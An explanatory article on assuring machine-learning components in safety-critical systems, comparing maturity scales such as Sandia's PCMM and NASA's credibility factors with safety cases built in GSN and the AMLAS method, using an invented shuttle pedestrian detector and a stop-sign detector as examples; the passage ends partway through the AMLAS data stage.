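# Maturity Scores and Structured Assurance Arguments for Machine Learning Components

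## Learned components and two ways of judging them

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. A pedestrian detector in a car is the usual example. Engineers feed labelled street images to a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the labels closely enough. In science and engineering, surrogate models learn in the same way to imitate a slow physics simulation, so that a designer can run thousands of cases quickly. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) follows one such network, which predicts the speed of a Greenland glacier from the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and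 colleagues, 2021) also counts the hardware and software that run the network as part of the component.

Before such a component goes into service, someone has to decide whether to trust it. An assessor can grade the work and evidence behind a model using a maturity scale, which is a set of ordered levels with written criteria. Another option is a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. (The broader term, assurance argument, also covers other required properties.) Medical-device engineers have developed a third approach, which requires more evidence for riskier decisions. Maturity scales and safety cases are both older than the current wave of machine learning, and engineers have turned to them because the checks used for ordinary software work poorly for learned components.

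### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Some vocabulary first. Verification checks that a product matches its specification or, for a simulation, that the code solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that the specification, or the set of equations, was the right one for the job. Uncertainty quantification puts numbers on how far an output may be off, given what the modellers do not know. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", meaning data they hold back while tuning a model. That is a different thing.)

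Engineers justify trust in conventional safety-critical software mainly by showing that it was developed rigorously. They write safety requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and verify each step against the one before. For cars, they follow ISO 26262, a functional safety standard that lists 83 software methods, from coding guidelines to types of unit test, and recommends each more or less strongly depending on the risk. This approach assumes that the specification they start from is complete.

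Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing still applies when a program lacks a specification or cannot be interpreted. They gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then computed the weighted share that an engineer could still apply, averaged over the standard's four risk classes. Without a specification, but with a program that people can interpret, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remains. With a specification but a program nobody can interpret, 97% of testing remains but only 26% of verification, because inspections and walkthroughs depend on a reader who understands the code. A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most 26% of verification remains for it. These percentages measure how much of the standard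 still applies, not how many more faults go undetected as a result.

Engineers can write only part of the missing specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, takes the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" and lists what it leaves open, including which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. The characteristics of a pedestrian are hard to specify, so examples have to define them instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, therefore calls for training and validation datasets that are "sufficient to encode the requirements". Salay and Czarnecki had already argued that a training set is not an adequate substitute for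 a specification. A specification covers every case that fits its terms, including cases nobody has collected, while a training set is a finite list that may not be representative. A good score on the training set doesn't verify anything either, because training fits the network to those same examples.

That leaves testing on fresh inputs. Burton writes the ideal requirement as a contract: for every input i, if A(i) holds then G(i, M(i)) holds. A stands for the assumptions about road and sensors, M(i) for the component's output, and G for the guarantees the output must meet. Nobody can check every possible image, so in practice engineers use a probability instead. Of the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often each occurs in service, the share that also satisfies G must reach an acceptance value. But the weights are unknown for an environment as varied as a street. A plain test count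 weights every sample equally, so it estimates this share fairly only if the testers chose samples that resemble the inputs met in service.

The amount of testing required is a problem in itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the rule of thumb that a system that has run for n hours without failure has about even odds of running another n hours without failure, if the tester has no other evidence. Commercial aircraft need catastrophic failure rates no worse than one in a billion hours, which would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate by testing alone. For self-driving cars, they consider a milder target of one death per billion miles, or roughly one in ten million hours, which is already about ten times better than human drivers in the United States. They find it plausible that the target should be a hundred or even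 a thousand times better than human drivers, given the likely public reaction to deaths. Demonstrating even the milder target would take more than 1,100 years of driving for one vehicle, or eleven years for a fleet of a hundred, with no failures or software updates during that time.

Aircraft can be certified because their engineers combine a feasible amount of testing with close examination of the design, which gives them reason to believe that the aircraft has few faults. This approach does not work for a learned component, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and cannot determine that behaviour by examining the finished component. Engineers at a 2024 seminar explained the problem in terms of fault models, as summarised by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. Engineers can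 decide what to check in hardware and ordinary code by using a tested theory of how these fail, but no such theory for trained networks is yet good enough for the purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore place as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with simpler, well-understood guards. They concede that this is hard when the guard itself has to perceive the road.

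### An invented shuttle and six ways it can fail

In this invented example, a driverless shuttle runs on a fixed loop of public streets between a railway station and a hospital, at no more than 15 km/h, with some passengers standing. A forward camera feeds a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian, and the planning software brakes when a box lies in or near the shuttle's path. The requirement on the detector, which follows a pattern from Hawkins and colleagues, is that at 20 metres from a crossing it shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. To make this measurable for the network, the shuttle's team uses a rule from the same guidance that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.

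The detector can fail its passengers, or the people on the street, in six ways:

1. Wrong or missing requirement. The box rule constrains the boxes that the network draws and leaves out the pedestrians for whom it draws none.
2. Data unlike operation. The training clips show people walking, and the detector ignores a skateboarder because nobody in the clips moved that fast.
3. Brittleness to small input changes. A few raindrops on the lens, which a human viewer would hardly notice, make a box vanish.
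4. Conditions that change after release. The hospital moves its entrance, and people on crutches and in wheelchairs start to cross where almost nobody crossed before.
5. Errors that look rare on average but cluster where they cause harm. The detector misses a person in only 20 frames out of 2,000, but the 20 are consecutive, and at ten frames a second the shuttle travels about eight metres without seeing the person in front of it.
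6. Hazards nobody listed. The team analysed collisions, and then a false detection makes the shuttle brake hard and a standing passenger falls.

The skateboarder is a realistic case. *PCICF*, a 2025 paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, takes it from ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Because of the fifth entry, Burton wants requirements to limit the number of successive errors and their spread across kinds of input, as well as the average error rate. Salay and Czarnecki add that dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them. On the sixth, Troubitsyna and colleagues report that seminar participants agreed some "unknown unknowns" will always remain for systems in the open world. More images would help with the second failure and perhaps the third, but not with the first, because a detector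 that meets a wrong requirement passes its tests.

### A row of levels and a tree of claims

A maturity assessment of the shuttle's detector would give each element a level, such as data 2, training 2, verification 1, validation 2 and uncertainty 0. Each level has a written criterion. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) sets out such criteria for physics simulations. An element is at level 0 when it has had little or no assessment and people rely on personal judgement. It reaches level 3 when independent outside reviewers have formally assessed essentially all of it. A manager can see at a glance that the detector's uncertainty has had little or no assessment.

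A safety case for the same detector would look like a tree. The top claim is that the detector meets its safety requirements on the station–hospital loop at up to 15 km/h. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the requirements capture what the shuttle needs, that the data represent the loop in all the weather in which it runs, and that the trained network meets the requirements on images it has never processed. Each of these divides again until a branch ends in a piece of evidence, such as a test report on night-time images from the hospital stop. Assumptions appear beside the claims, where a reader can dispute them. This tree is one branch of a larger one for the whole vehicle because, as Troubitsyna and colleagues stress, safety is a property of the system and not of a single component.

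The scale grades the work done, while a safety case is an argument for a claim about a particular use. Oberkampf and colleagues state that their scale does not assess whether the accuracy of the predictions satisfies any requirement. A detector that misses one child in fifty could in principle score 3 in every column, provided that the team had measured the miss rate carefully and outsiders had reviewed the measurement. In a safety case, the team would have to say whether one in fifty is acceptable on this loop at this speed. But a safety case's argument tree can look complete even when a strong claim is supported only by a report with little evidence, and that report would score low on a scale with strict criteria for evidence.

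### Where the two traditions come from

Maturity scales grew out of quality management in manufacturing. Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free* (1979) set out five stages by which a company adopts quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM adapted these to software under Watts Humphrey, who took the idea to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. The US government had asked for a way to assess the capability of its software contractors. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes the resulting five levels, named Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Managed and Optimizing. They form an ordinal scale, meaning that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. The levels graded an organisation's way of working. A contractor at level 1 might still deliver a good program through what Paulk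 and colleagues call the heroics of its staff, but a customer had no grounds to expect that its next program would also be good. Paulk and colleagues also complain that too many people mistook an early questionnaire, which the institute had meant as a simple aid, for the model itself.

Simulation experts later applied the idea to individual modelling efforts rather than organisations. NASA issued an interim standard in 2006 as part of its response to the loss of the spacecraft Columbia, and the latest revision is the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). The Sandia model appeared in 2007.

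The consultancy Risktec, in *Regulatory reform*, traces British safety cases to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. They spread next to chemical plants, after explosions and releases forced governments to act. Barrell (1992), then head of the British regulator's offshore safety division, wrote that the 1974 explosion at Flixborough profoundly shaped the country's approach to major hazards on land, and the Seveso accident in Italy two years later led to legislation on major accidents. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992, and a British defence standard brought safety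 cases into military procurement in 1996.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) connects this spread to a change in how regulators worked. Regulators used to prescribe detailed technical requirements, and companies showed that they had met them. Under the newer approach, regulators set goals and companies must argue that they have reached them, which leaves room for technology that the rule-writers had not foreseen. Cullen wanted the safety case to assure the operators first and the regulator only second.

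Both traditions now cover learned components. On the scale side, NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its simulation standard. On the argument side, the AMLAS guidance of 2021 and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, both build on the safety case. The car industry, whose 83 methods fitted so badly, got a dedicated specification in December 2024, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A month later, BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), a worked example that applies the specification to a learned object detector to build an assurance argument.

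## The case for maturity scales

*Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reports that customers of a simulation used to have little to rely on except the experience and judgement of the analyst who ran it. Oberkampf and colleagues, who wrote the first version of that model at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted a firmer basis for trust. They "flatly reject" the claim that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better. They also argue against trusting anything a certain admired scientist produces, because such rare individuals cannot do all the work in a large, high-consequence analysis. A maturity scale lists the necessary work, so that customers can rely on that list instead of on reputation.

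Supporters of scales point first to the cost. An assessor compares work that already exists with a page or two of criteria, and on some projects a single manager knows enough to fill in the whole table. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on trust in simulation architectures, still credits the Sandia model with allowing a quick assessment of strengths and weaknesses. (Reaching a higher level is another matter. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that the cost in time and resources rises significantly with each one.)

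A shared scale also lets a manager compare unlike projects, as NASA argues in its February 2026 handbook. Commercial aviation can use many hours of flight testing to reduce the risk of relying on models, but NASA often builds one-of-a-kind systems that it can barely test in operation, so it depends more on models. Its managers receive analyses of structures, fluids and electrical controls, most of which follow standards written for a single discipline, and they need one framework for judging them all. The handbook also cites a study of surgical checklists in which deaths and complications fell, but this is only an analogy, since a checklist is simpler than a graded scale.

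Maturity scales can also help with planning. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, recommend setting a target level that suits the intended application, then using the gap between target and achieved levels to set priorities and allocate resources. They add that a discussion of the supporting evidence must accompany the scores.

Finally, a team can use a scale long before it has an argument to defend. On the first day of a project, most entries will be 0, and the criteria for level 1 serve as a list of what to do next. Oberkampf and colleagues consider level 0 often appropriate for early scoping studies and low-stakes systems. They also found that assessors were generally unfamiliar with many of the concepts in the table and learned them by filling it in. Sharing the completed table, they found, started conversations with customers that would not otherwise have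 happened.

### How the Sandia model works

The Predictive Capability Maturity Model covers simulations that solve the equations of physics numerically. It has six elements, each with levels from 0 to 3. The table below gives the question behind each element and the achieved and required levels from a worked example by Oberkampf and colleagues.

| Element | Question for the assessor | Achieved | Required |
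|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | What has the team simplified or left out of the system's shape? | 1 | 2 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | How far do the models rest on physics, and how much tuning to data do they need? | 2 | 2 |
| Code verification | Do faulty algorithms, bugs or poor software practice corrupt the results? | 1 | 1 |
| Solution verification | Do numerical errors or human slips corrupt the results? | 0 | 2 |
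| Model validation | How carefully has the team compared results with experiments? | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | How thoroughly has the team traced uncertainties through to the output? | 0 | 3 |

Each cell of the full table holds a few short criteria. For uncertainty, a team at level 0 runs the simulation with single fixed values and relies on judgement. At level 1 it feeds uncertain inputs through the model but doesn't separate natural variation from lack of knowledge. At level 2 it separates them and measures how sensitive the output is to most parameters. Level 3 requires a comprehensive treatment with no significant simplifying assumptions, and independent peer review. Each level also includes the criteria of the levels below it. If a team meets only some of a level's criteria, as often happens, the assessor can give a score in tenths, such as 1.5 for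 a team halfway between levels 1 and 2.

Neither validation nor uncertainty may score more than two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. This limit exists because a comparison with experiment is hard to interpret if nobody knows how much of the simulation's answer is numerical error. A wrong model with a large numerical error may happen to match the measurements.

Oberkampf and colleagues want people who know an element in detail to score its actual state, rather than one that would "look good" in a review. The project sets its required levels afterwards, using the same criteria, because scoring is more objective when assessors keep it separate from the project's needs. A colour then shows whether each element meets its requirement. Green means that it does, and yellow, pink and red mean that it falls short by up to one, two or three levels. In the example, physics fidelity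 and code verification are green, solution verification is pink and uncertainty is red.

A manager would have to spend part of the next month checking numerical errors as well as working on uncertainty. Under the rule about verification, uncertainty cannot rise above 2 while solution verification is at 0, and the project requires 3. Even a small improvement in uncertainty would still be useful to the person making the decision. Oberkampf and colleagues imagine a team that moves from 0 to 1 and discovers that variation in the strength of welded joints has a large effect on the result. The prediction is no more accurate than before, but the decision-maker now knows one reason to be careful with it.

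Sandia's second generation of the model added depth and clarity to the six elements, and the third required assessors to judge the quality of the evidence. Hills and colleagues report that, even after these revisions, assessments differed significantly in approach and rigour and seemed to have little impact. Sandia still considered the model important enough to its weapons work to review the whole model and produce a fourth generation.

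### NASA's eleven factors

NASA's 2024 standard contains 43 requirements for models and simulations. It is mandatory for a project only where a directive adopts it, but NASA highly recommends it for models that support critical decisions. The standard's appendix on credibility uses levels from 0 to 4, where 0 means insufficient evidence.

Earlier versions had a single assessment, made after the results were in. The 2024 revision splits it in two, since some teams only build models and others only use them. The capability assessment takes place by the time the developers release the model, and has five factors: data pedigree, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the development process. The results assessment takes place after someone has used the model for a particular purpose, and has six factors: use assessment (how well the proposed use matches permitted and earlier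 uses), input pedigree, uncertainty characterisation, robustness of the results, technical review, and management of the process of use. A company that sells a pedestrian detector could thus be responsible for the capability factors, and the operator of the vehicle for the results factors.

Data pedigree and validation matter most for a learned component. Their criteria, in condensed form, are as follows.

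| Level | Data pedigree | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The team knows all the data and can trace them fully to the real system. All are acceptable in accuracy, precision and uncertainty. | Every output agrees with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, across the whole range of operation. |
| 3 | The team knows all the data and can trace them to a sufficiently representative source. The significant data are acceptable. | All important outputs agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, across a significant part of the range. |
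| 2 | The team can trace most data to formal documents, knows how it identifies the significant data, and has at least estimated all uncertainties. | At least some important outputs agree with measurements on a representative system, at points within the range. |
| 1 | The team can trace some data to informal documents and knows the sources of all significant data. | The intended use is clear, and the conceptual model, requirements and specifications are correct and address the problem sufficiently. |
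| 0 | Insufficient evidence. | Insufficient evidence. |

NASA gives no partial credit. A team that meets all but one of the conditions for level 3 stays at level 2, whereas a Sandia assessor could have given it 2.8. NASA encourages managers to set a threshold for each factor early, so that developers can plan their effort around it. A bar chart or radar plot then shows the achieved levels against the thresholds. NASA advises against combining the factors.

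A team may validate a surrogate model against a more detailed simulation instead of against measurements, but the simulation must itself meet the conditions for the level that the team wants. The glacier network from the previous section, for example, imitates an ice simulation. If that simulation deserves a 2 for validation, comparing the network with it can justify a score of at most 2 for the network.

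### Fitting the scales to learned models

A learned component scores low on physics fidelity in Sandia's original table, however well it is built. Oberkampf and colleagues assign level 0 on this criterion to any "fully empirical" model, one that consists entirely of statistical fits to experimental data. A neural network that learns only from examples meets this definition, and no amount of testing would raise its score. The low score is reasonable as a warning, because a fit to data offers no physical grounds for trusting predictions beyond the data. But a manager cannot use it to tell a carefully built network from a carelessly built one.

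NASA kept its factors and explained how to apply them. According to the NASA handbook, machine-learned surrogates that support critical decisions are subject to the same credibility and risk evaluations as any other model. They have all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation they imitate, plus some of their own. The guidance is meant for AI that predicts how a real system will respond. It applies less to chatbots, image generators and most note-taking tools, for which NASA recommends criteria from the AI field.

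Much of the guidance concerns training data. To assess a learned model, engineers must understand where its data came from, what choices its developers made in building and training it, and how it performs on data independent of the training set. NASA calls data curation "perhaps the most significant component" of the evidence. It suggests that teams show that they have enough data to fit every parameter to the necessary confidence, that the data include abnormal as well as normal conditions, that they have looked for coincidental patterns, and that the data are not so clean that the model fails on noisy real inputs. The condition about parameters comes from classical statistics and is hard to apply literally to modern networks, many of which have more parameters than training examples. The other conditions apply well to these networks. Looking for coincidental patterns, for example, could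 reveal that a network recognises pedestrians by the crossing they usually stand on.

Developers of many "open" models publish the weights, the network's internal numbers, but not the training data. An engineer can then inspect and modify the model without knowing what it learned from, and NASA warns that this may make evaluation "difficult or impossible". This would be a serious obstacle under the standard's criteria, because even level 1 for data pedigree requires the sources of all significant data.

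Sandia changed the elements themselves and put data first. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* explains that physics supplies most of a conventional simulation, with data used to adjust some parameters and check the result, while a learned model depends mainly on the data. The laboratory's revised process therefore replaces geometric fidelity with data representation, which concerns whether the data represent the relevant population. It also replaces physics fidelity with domain awareness, which concerns whether the model preserves the phenomena it needs to preserve. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) explains that the new name is broader because people use machine learning on many problems where physical principles are not the only ones worth preserving.

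Acquesta thinks validation and uncertainty quantification carry over most easily, because machine learning researchers already work on both. *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2021) describes a project that set out to apply the old model's workflow to a classifier of signals recorded in checks on the nuclear stockpile. The planning argument for scales applies to this learned model too, because the team wanted to separate unavoidable noise from uncertainty that a better model could reduce, and to use its computing and sampling on the second.

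Verification is harder to adapt to machine learning. Code verification still applies, since a training program can have bugs like any other, but solution verification is a problem. In solution verification, engineers check whether the computer has solved the equations accurately, for instance by refining the grid of calculation points and measuring how fast the error shrinks. Oldfield (2023), also at Sandia, points out that learned models do not start with equations and suggests that the field may want to reconsider the term. Acquesta thinks that similar principles must still apply but finds this one of the hardest elements to define. Large enough networks can provably approximate a very wide class of functions, but that doesn't guarantee that training will find a good approximation. Training may stop at a local minimum, where no small adjustment helps even though a much better network exists.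 Until someone defines a replacement for solution verification, the 2007 rule that limits validation scores by verification scores lacks one of its two inputs.

Sandia News replaces solution verification with explainability, which covers whether the model's customers can understand its solutions. Acquesta lists explainability separately from a combined element for code and solution verification. Acquesta's arrangement seems better because solution verification estimated error, and a customer may find an explanation clear even when the output is wrong.

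Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, address part of this problem by grading the explanations. Their proposal has four rows, each with levels 0 to 3:

- **Choice of model.** A team that uses a black box need not justify it at level 0. It must explain partially at level 1, fully at level 2 and rigorously at level 3 why a more complex model is better.
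- **Explanations.** The team has none at level 0 and some at level 1. At level 2 it must explain both individual outputs and the model's overall behaviour, and assess those explanations. At level 3 it must do so comprehensively.
- **Review.** This rises from the team's own judgement, through informal and then formal review inside the institution, to independent review from outside.
- **Assumptions.** At level 0 the team simply assumes that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships in the data. By level 3 it may make no significant assumption of that kind.

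Explanations need to be assessed because they are approximations of the model. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced a detector, for example, may misrepresent how the network reached its output. Goode and colleagues acknowledge that explainability has no agreed standards and that researchers have paid little attention to checking explanations, so an assessor at level 2 has few established tests to use. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues presented the levels again in March 2025, in *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, and still labelled them the "current state" of a proposal.

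Elements like Sandia's have also appeared in work on turbulence. An abstract in the symposium session *Methods for Uncertainty Quantification, Sensitivity Analysis, and Prediction 2* describes a learned correction to a turbulence model, which its developers evaluated for data provenance, domain knowledge, explainability, code correctness, validation and uncertainty. They tested it on flows unlike its training data and report improvements for flows along walls, jets and hypersonic boundary layers. All these examples come from science and engineering simulation, and Goode and colleagues leave open what would have to change for machine learning in general. (Software companies have separate rubrics for learned components in production, such as the ML Test Score.)

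### Scoring the shuttle's detector

NASA's factors fit the shuttle's pedestrian detector only loosely, because it recognises what is in front of a camera and doesn't predict how a system will respond. They are still specific enough to try on it. The scores below and the facts behind them are invented.

The team's data scores 2 for **data pedigree**. The team filmed three quarters of its clips on the loop and has formal records of the camera, date and labeller for each. The remaining quarter came from an older project in another city, and nobody knows who drew the boxes. The team has a written method for identifying the clips that matter most, and it has relabelled a sample from both sources to estimate the error rate. The data cannot reach level 3 while a quarter of it has no known history.

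**Validation: 2.** On test drives around the loop, the detector's boxes agreed well with hand-drawn boxes. But all the drives took place on dry days, and the shuttle will also run at night and in the rain. The tests are within the range of operation but do not cover a significant part of it.

The detector scores 1 for **use assessment**. It is the right type of model for the job and produces the outputs that the planning software needs, but nobody has used it in service before, and NASA allows no more than level 1 for a first use. To raise the score, the team would need a record of similar uses, perhaps from a trial period with an attendant on board, rather than better test results.

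Suppose the operator's thresholds are 3, 3 and 1. The detector falls one level short on both data and validation, so the next month's work is fairly obvious. The team can trace or discard the old clips in a few days and spend the rest of the month filming at night and in the rain.

A strict assessor might object to the validation score, though. NASA allows a validation level above 1 only if the model also meets the conditions for level 1, which include requirements that are correct and address the problem sufficiently. The shuttle team's box rule fails this condition because it ignores missed pedestrians. An assessor who noticed this would have to give the detector 0 for validation, and filming more rainy nights wouldn't raise the score until someone rewrote the requirement.

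## The case for structured arguments: AMLAS

The validation score for the shuttle's detector depended on whether an assessor noticed that the box rule ignores missed pedestrians. Supporters of safety cases would rather not rely on that, so they want the team to write down why a detector that meets the box rule would keep people on the crossing safe. A reviewer who reads that reasoning has a good chance of finding the gap.

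*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, separates safety from reliability and performance. A claim about safety holds only for a given system, role, environment and set of hazards. For example, a detector that misses one stop sign in a hundred might be acceptable in a car that also has a map of the signs and dangerous in a car without one, even though the test report would be identical. An engineer therefore has to explain why the report is good enough for a particular car. A reviewer can also see from the explanation what would undermine it, such as an out-of-date map.

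Another reason to ask for an argument is that machine learning has no established safety practice. Developers' approaches vary widely, so an inspector cannot simply check that a team followed the usual steps. Paterson and colleagues conclude that developers must be able to explain how they made the component safe enough. They add that engineers also turned to safety cases when ordinary software spread quickly into safety-related systems. Although NASA grades its simulations on a scale, a NASA report on increasingly autonomous aircraft calls an assurance case "the most suitable method to formalize the arguments and evidence". *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which quotes that report, also found that the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases.

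### The parts of an argument

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main elements. Five of them appear in this invented fragment about the shuttle's detector.

| Element | Purpose | Text in the example |
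|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The detector finds pedestrians on or close to the hospital crossing at night. |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope of the claim | Description of the station–hospital loop, issue 3 |
| Assumption | A statement that the team relies on without supporting it | The street lamps at the crossing are working. |
| Justification | A reason for including the claim or wording it this way | Night needs its own claim because a third of the shuttle's trips take place after dark. |
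| Solution | A reference to evidence | Report on detector tests with night-time images from the hospital stop |

An arrow with a solid head runs from the goal to the solution and means "supported by". Arrows with hollow heads run from the goal to the other three elements and mean "in the context of". By drawing the solid arrow, the team asserts that the report is enough to establish the claim. A reviewer can dispute this, perhaps because everyone in the test images wore light clothing. If the council starts to switch off the lamps at midnight after release, the operator can use the assumption to trace the change to this claim and see that the test report no longer supports it.

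A strategy, the remaining element, explains how a claim divides into smaller ones. The team might place a goal above this fragment, that the detector finds pedestrians on the whole loop. The strategy "argument over lighting conditions" would then divide it into separate goals for day, dusk and night. The team is asserting that meeting all three goals is enough to meet the one above. Someone who knows the route might ask about low winter sun, which falls under "day" but can blind a camera.

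The rules of the notation prevent some confusion. A goal must be a full sentence, whereas a solution can only name a piece of evidence, so a team cannot present a claim such as "tests prove the detector safe" as evidence. No goal may support itself, even through a chain of other goals. An assumption applies to the whole argument below its goal, while a justification applies only to the element next to it.

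A correctly drawn diagram can still contain a bad argument. The Assurance Case Working Group states that using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument" and recommends evaluating a diagram by arguing against it. People can do so with defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim or a step in an argument might be wrong. According to a formal description of the notation by fortiss, a research institute in Munich, a defeater can challenge any element. In the shuttle example, "Nobody in the test images wore dark clothes" would be a defeater for the solution.

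### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method for building this kind of argument while a team develops a learned component. At the end of each of its six stages, the team fills in an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks. The top goal of the first pattern reads "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment", and the team replaces the words in brackets with the name of its component. Other blanks are for artefacts, which are the documents, datasets and test results the team produces along the way. Paterson and colleagues offer patterns partly to save effort and partly because engineers who reuse an old argument in an unsuitable setting may get a dangerous result.

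| Stage | Main inputs | Activity | Artefacts | Top claim of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which safety requirements apply to the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. |
| 2. Requirements | Allocated requirements; descriptions of the system and environment | Translate them into ML safety requirements and validate these | ML safety requirements; validation results | The development of the model satisfies the allocated requirements. |
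| 3. Data management | ML safety requirements | Define data requirements, then create and validate datasets | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; generation log; validation results | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient. |
| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | The model; development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient. |
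| 5. Model verification | The model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Test the model independently and, where possible, prove properties of it | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The model satisfies the ML safety requirement (one claim for each). |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system and environment; specification of the target hardware and software | Record assumptions, check the hardware and software, and test the integrated component | Assumptions log; platform validation report; integration test plan and results | The component, once deployed, satisfies the allocated requirements. |

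The stages run alongside development, and the team often returns to an earlier stage because of a finding in a later one. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. Hawkins (2025) follows the same detector and adds some details in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, the worked example that BSI published.

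### Scoping and requirements

The team first decides how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. From the number of stop signs that the car will meet in that distance, it gets an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign as the car approaches, so the team next works out how many of those frames the detector needs to get right. This depends on the frame rate and on the software that decides when to brake. The car also needs enough distance to stop comfortably from its top speed on a bad road. The analysis leads to three safety requirements:

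- **SR1:** The detector correctly detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** In each frame, the probability that it identifies a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is less than 1%.
- **SR3:** It detects stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These numbers make sense only for this car. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate just under 1% would allow the detector to report a nonexistent stop sign roughly every three seconds. That is tolerable if the decision software brakes only after detecting the sign in several frames, but not if it reacts to a single frame. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without machine learning may also reduce the burden on the learned component. A human supervisor may help too, but the team has to allow for people's tendency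 to trust automation too much.

In the second stage, the team turns SR1 to SR3 into ML safety requirements, which it can test on the model. Paterson and colleagues expect at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness. The performance requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This metric combines recall (the share of real signs the detector finds) with precision (the share of its detections that are real). A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The robustness requirement, MLR2, is for the detector to still meet MLR1 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden.

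The team then has to show that a detector that meets MLR1 and MLR2 would also satisfy SR1 to SR3. It can ask domain experts to review the requirements, or simulate a system that meets them and observe the results. This step is central to the argument, but it is the weakest part of the published example. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold can rarely capture safety, yet their performance requirement is a single composite score, in which a good result on one of the three safety requirements can offset a poor result on another.

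The justification for the SR3 threshold also contains a logical error. The team proposes to show that an overlap too small for MLR1 also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. They need to show the converse, that a box more than 1.2 metres out always has too little overlap. Otherwise the detector could pass MLR1 with boxes that break the limit. A defender of AMLAS could fairly reply that readers can find this mistake only because the method requires the team to write the step down.

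### Data and training

In the third stage, the team writes data requirements that encode MLR1 and MLR2. They cover four properties:

- **Relevance.** The images must be sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera, and the signs in them must be ones found on UK roads. The team's images came from Germany and from a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance. The team removed the signs that do not apply in Britain.
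- **Accuracy.** Each box must contain the entire sign, even when something hides part of it. The team trained its labellers and checked a random sample of their boxes.
- **Balance.** The dataset must contain equal numbers of samples for each road sign in the Highway Code. Some wildlife warnings were rare, so the team merged them into one class, and it left out some of the plentiful speed-limit signs.
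- **Completeness.** The data must represent each viable combination of the six conditions in MLR2. Heavy rain was scarce, so the team added synthetic images.

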